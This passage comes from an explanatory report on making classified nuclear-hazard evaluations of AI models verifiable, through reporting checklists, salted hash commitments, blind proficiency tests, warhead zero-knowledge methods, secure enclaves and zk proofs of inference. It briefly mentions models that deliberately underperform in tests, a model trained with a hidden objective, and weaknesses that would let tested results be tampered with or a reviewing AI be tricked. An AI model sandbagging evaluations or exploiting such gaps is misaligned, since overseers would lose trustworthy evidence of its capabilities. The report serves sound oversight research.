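| Human comparison | Who took the same test and how the testers recruited them, or why nobody did | The group's scores by topic |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, whether the testers fixed the decision rule in advance, the time left before release, whether experts disagreed | What they disagreed about, and detailed forecasts for the next model |

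STREAM's checklist has no separate items for the dates of testing or the hours testers spent. Both would be easy to add, and the hours matter a great deal in red teaming.

The decision rule is probably the most useful item. In one of McCaslin and colleagues' examples, a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, is strong evidence that a model lacks expert laboratory skills, while a higher score only calls for more testing. NNSA could publish a similar rule without releasing any test questions. Readers would then know the numerical threshold behind "no serious concern".

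A developer can leave sensitive details out of the card without losing points if it confirms there that it gave them to an independent party, and that party provides a statement about them. For a nuclear test, NNSA would have to show the details to a cleared reviewer outside the agency, because Anthropic doesn't have them. Anthropic could then print the reviewer's statement.

STREAM grades only the reporting, so a card could get full marks for a badly designed test or for made-up figures. But a reader who knows that three people graded 40 questions with the safeguards on can at least object to the method.

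### A sealed record

A tester who has filled in a form can still change the underlying records later. A cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file, makes such changes detectable because changing even one comma produces a completely different string. For a good hash function, nobody has found a practical way to work back from the string to the file, or to make two files with the same string.

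NNSA could use hashes like this:

1. Before the test, it puts the questions, answer key and grading rules in a file, adds a long random number called a salt, and publishes the file's hash.
2. After the test, it makes a second file with the model's own hash, the transcripts, the grades, the verdict and a new salt, and publishes that hash too.
3. It keeps both files, including the salts, in a classified archive.
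4. Later, a cleared auditor recalculates the hashes and compares them with the published ones.

If they match, nobody has altered the files since NNSA published the hashes. Cryptographers call this a commitment. According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a commitment must be hiding, so that the published string leaks nothing about the contents, and binding, so that the tester can't later open it to show different contents.

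Without the salt, the commitment may not hide the result. Suppose NNSA published a hash of the verdict alone, and only three verdicts were possible. Anyone could hash all three phrases in under a second and see which one matched. With a random 256-bit salt, they would also have to guess the salt, which has more than 10^77 possible values. Adding the secret questions to the file makes it harder to guess, but without a salt, a former tester who remembered the questions could still try each possible result.

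*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposed another use of hashes for sensitive subjects such as bioterrorism. The evaluator publishes the questions with hashed answers, so that anyone can test a model without seeing the answers. This would be a bad idea for bomb design. If an answer is a number with three significant figures and a reader knows its order of magnitude, there are only 900 possibilities to try. The reader could use the hash to confirm the right one, and cleared staff must not give that kind of confirmation.

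A commitment proves that the sealed material has not changed, but it does not show whether the test questions are good. A tester could still run five tests, seal all of them and later open only the most convenient one. A numbered public list of every sealed test would make that harder. If NNSA published a single hash after seeing the result, an auditor could not tell whether the agency had set the grading rules before seeing it.

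No public document describes a classified AI test that used this method, although it would cost almost nothing. A classification reviewer would have to approve publishing the string, and someone would have to make sure the salts weren't lost.

### Blind proficiency tests

Forensic and drug-testing laboratories sometimes receive samples whose contents the sender already knows. If the analysts don't know which samples these are, their results show how well the laboratory does in ordinary work. AI testers could be checked the same way. The rest of this example is an illustration, not an existing proposal for nuclear tests.

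An assessor outside NNSA, perhaps one of the research centres that Mingyan Liu suggested for hacking tests, would prepare 20 models known to give serious nuclear help. The assessor would mix them with harmless ones and send them all to NNSA's testers as if they were ordinary commercial models. The public would learn only how many of each kind the testers flagged. These counts would reveal nothing about bomb design, but they would give readers the detection rate, which they need to judge how far to trust a verdict that a model is harmless.

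Catching all 20 wouldn't prove that the rate is 100%. If the true rate is *d*, the probability of catching all 20 is *d*^20. The lowest rate that still has at least a 5% chance of a perfect result is therefore:

*d* = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.86

So the testers could claim, with 95% confidence, a detection rate of at least 86%. Other results give these lower bounds:

| Dangerous models caught | Detection rate is at least |
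|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 55% |
| 10 of 10 | 74% |
| 19 of 20 | 78% |
| 20 of 20 | 86% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |

If a tester detects 86% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, a clean verdict would lower a reader's estimate of the chance of danger from 10% to about 1.6%. The test needs to include harmless models because a tester who flagged every model would also catch all 20 dangerous ones.

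The calculation assumes that the 20 models resemble the dangerous models NNSA might meet, and that whether the testers catch one has little bearing on whether they catch the next. If the assessor made all 20 by training the same model on the same secret documents, the testers might catch them all by the same sign and still miss a model that had worked out a design without those documents. A model that deliberately does badly in tests would be even harder to imitate.

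The bigger problem is having to build these models at all. Each could give expert help with weapons to anyone who stole a copy, and its file would presumably count as Restricted Data. The assessor would have to build the models inside a classified facility, keep them on isolated computers and delete them afterwards. Even with those precautions, it is hard to justify making 20 of them to measure how well a test works when the test is meant to keep even one such model from reaching the public.

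A safer version would train the models on invented secrets, such as the properties of a material that doesn't exist, and see whether the testers could extract them. This would measure how well the testers can elicit information, but not how well they recognize a dangerous answer. Anthropic tried something similar for a different danger in 2025, when it trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify the objective, which three of them did.

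### Lessons from nuclear warheads

Arms control researchers have long worked on a related problem. A country that promises to dismantle a warhead must convince foreign inspectors that the object in the container is genuine, without showing them how it works. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes older proposals that measure a few attributes, such as the mass of plutonium and the ratio of two of its isotopes. A device called an information barrier hides the measurements from the inspectors and shows them only a yes or a no.

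Both sides have to trust the device. The owner fears that it secretly records the measurements, while the inspectors fear that a hidden switch can make it approve anything. Taking it apart together wouldn't rule out either possibility if it used a modern digital chip, because nobody can yet fully inspect the chip's tiny circuits, as *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) points out. The device in that paper used analogue electronics instead, and could distinguish highly enriched uranium from a fake made of depleted uranium.

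An AI reviewer could also serve as an information barrier. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) discusses having an AI read a company's code and tell human inspectors only about treaty breaches. Scher sees much the same difficulty with trust, because the inspectors would need to know that the right review ran every time and that nobody had tricked the reviewing AI.

In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method that never records the secret measurement at all. It is a zero-knowledge protocol, meaning that it convinces the inspectors that a claim is true and tells them nothing else. It compares the object with a template, a warhead that both sides accept as genuine:

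1. In private, the owner loads two identical sets of detectors with the negative of the template's neutron image. If 300 neutrons would pass through the template at some point and the target is 1,000, the owner loads 700 there.
2. The inspectors choose at random which set goes behind the template and which behind the object.
3. A neutron source shines through both, and the detectors add the new neutrons to the number already loaded.
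4. If the object matches the template, every detector ends at about 1,000. The inspectors see two blank images and learn nothing about the design.

An owner with a fake could load one set of detectors to match it, but half the time the inspectors would put a different set behind the fake, and the images wouldn't be blank. The chance of passing ten separate rounds this way is 1 in 1,024. *ZKPs* (2020) describes a version that uses photographic film, and *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports an experiment that confirmed key parts of the method. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) presents a software prototype that tracks warheads using commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. But as of May 2026, no state had tried to verify warhead dismantlement under a treaty with another party.

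The warhead method doesn't carry over to AI testing, mainly because there is no template to compare a model against. Two warheads of the same design produce matching neutron measurements, but two dangerous models need not resemble each other in any way. Checking that two model files are identical is easy, but it doesn't show what either model can do. AI testing also requires a weapon designer to judge whether an answer would help a bomb maker, while counting neutrons takes no judgement.

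The inspectors' random choice would be easier to apply to AI evaluations. NNSA could seal a pool of 1,000 questions, and a cleared auditor could pick 100 at random after the company had delivered its model. NNSA could not then choose only the questions that the model would fail. The result would still depend on the quality of the pool. The 2017 work makes the same point about warheads, where every measurement depends on the template being authentic.

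### Secure hardware

In a classified nuclear evaluation of an AI model, NNSA wants to keep its questions secret and the developer wants to protect its model. Unclassified evaluators have the same conflict with developers, and *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements protect the evaluators' secrets particularly badly.

A secure enclave can protect both. It is a shielded part of a computer that encrypts its memory so even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip also signs a hash of the software it is running, using a secret the manufacturer built in. Both sides can check this signature, called an attestation, before they send anything.

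*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses an enclave to link a score to a particular test. The developer uploads an encrypted model, and the auditor uploads encrypted questions and the program that grades the answers. The enclave runs the test and issues a signed record containing the score and the hashes of the model, the questions and the program. Users can later check that the model answering them is the one that was tested.

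Schnabl and colleagues tested their prototype on a small, compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (fragments of words), compared with $2.61 on similar processors without an enclave. Companies normally run such models on graphics chips, which cost $0.12 for the same number of tokens, so the prototype cost about 48 times the normal amount. Most of the difference comes from using ordinary processors, and the researchers expect a version on suitable graphics chips to cost as little as five times the normal amount.

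AI developers have tried enclaves on graphics chips too. In 2024, Anthropic and the British institute ran a pilot with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for joint work on private data. They used an old public model, GPT-2, and five rows of a biology dataset, so neither side risked a real secret. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the pilot took 28 minutes. The transfer and computing took 71 seconds, and the participants spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

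In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced tests of a small proprietary Gemini model from Google DeepMind by AVERI, an AI evaluation institute, and Singapore's AI safety institute. Neither institute could see the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and Google could not see their prompts or the model's replies, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI used reserved prompts that no model had ever processed, covering nuclear hazards among other subjects. The enclave adds less than 5% to the computation, although that figure comes from earlier work on the chip, not the pilot.

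*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) discloses weaknesses in the pilot. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip manufacturer don't work together against them. In the pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and signed and verified the attestation. Some of Google's code was proprietary, so AVERI could not inspect all of it, and outsiders could not rebuild the operating system to confirm that it matched the published source. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement, but an intelligence agency with secret questions might not accept it.

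Isaac and colleagues think the method will be particularly important for very sensitive tests, including those by government bodies. In March 2026, CAISI agreed to study such methods with OpenMined for cases where the data, the model or the questions must stay confidential. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) gives national security as one possible reason for confidentiality. The agreement is for research, and the announcement doesn't mention a classified test.

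NNSA may not need an enclave to hide its questions, because it can run the company's model in its own facility. It would benefit more from the enclave's signed record. NNSA could publish a statement, signed by the chip, that a model with a given hash scored below the limit on a test with a given hash. Readers would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the signature covers only what happens inside the enclave. AVERI's staff decrypted the replies and graded them themselves. If weapon designers did the same, the signature would cover the model's answers but not the grades. The method also suits a fixed list of questions better than a conversation in which an expert improvises.

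Charnock and colleagues think enclaves and zero-knowledge tools must become more efficient and easier to operate before evaluators can rely on them at scale. In the pilots, legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing, which suggests that making enclaves easier to operate is now harder than making them more efficient.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's answers

A zero-knowledge proof can perform some of an enclave's functions without requiring anyone to trust a chip. The developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model, runs the model, and produces a proof that the committed model gave a certain output for a certain input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) combines such proofs into a certificate that a private model reached a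 stated score on public questions. An evaluation of a model's nuclear knowledge would also need to hide the questions, for example by publishing only a commitment to them.

A company that sees the audit data before it commits to a model could adjust the model to pass. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* describes a certification process with this weakness. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a newer kind of proof that avoids it by having the developer commit to a model before the auditor chooses the inputs.

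The main obstacle has been the amount of computing a proof requires. In May 2026, *Speaking at AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) put this at more than 1,000 times what running the model takes. Two systems from November 2026 need much less. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, and Solberg (2026) presented a rival in *Sable*. Pogorelec (2026) gives FlashProve's overhead in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

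| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model proved | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | About 32 billion parameters |
| Overhead compared with running the model | 70 to 95 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Hides the model's weights | Yes | No |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| What the proof covers | One token by default, optionally a whole reply | Every token of a reply, and where it stops |

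At Sable's price of 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, proving 200 answers of that length from a model with 32 billion parameters would cost about $13 and take one graphics chip around five hours. The cost is trivial compared with the salaries of the experts who write the questions. Proofs would cost more for larger models, which the leading commercial ones presumably are, and for AI agents that work on a problem for days, because they produce far more text.

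Both systems have gaps that would matter in a nuclear evaluation. Each Sable proof leaks a little about the model, and about 20,000 proofs are enough to expose a private one, so Solberg recommends Sable for models that are already public. Sable also proves the answers of a simplified version of the model that uses only whole numbers. On a standard collection of text, that version's first choice of next token matched the original's 86.3% of the time. FlashProve hides the weights, but Solberg notes that it accepts a truncated reply as complete. If the dangerous detail came in the last paragraph, a tester could remove it and the proof would still pass.

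A proof can cover grading done by a computer program, such as comparing multiple-choice answers with a sealed key, but it can't show that a weapon designer was right to call an answer harmless. It also applies only to the exact model the developer committed to. If NNSA removed a model's safeguards by retraining it, the tested version would have a different hash from the one on sale, and someone with access to both would have to vouch that the tested version was made from the one on sale.
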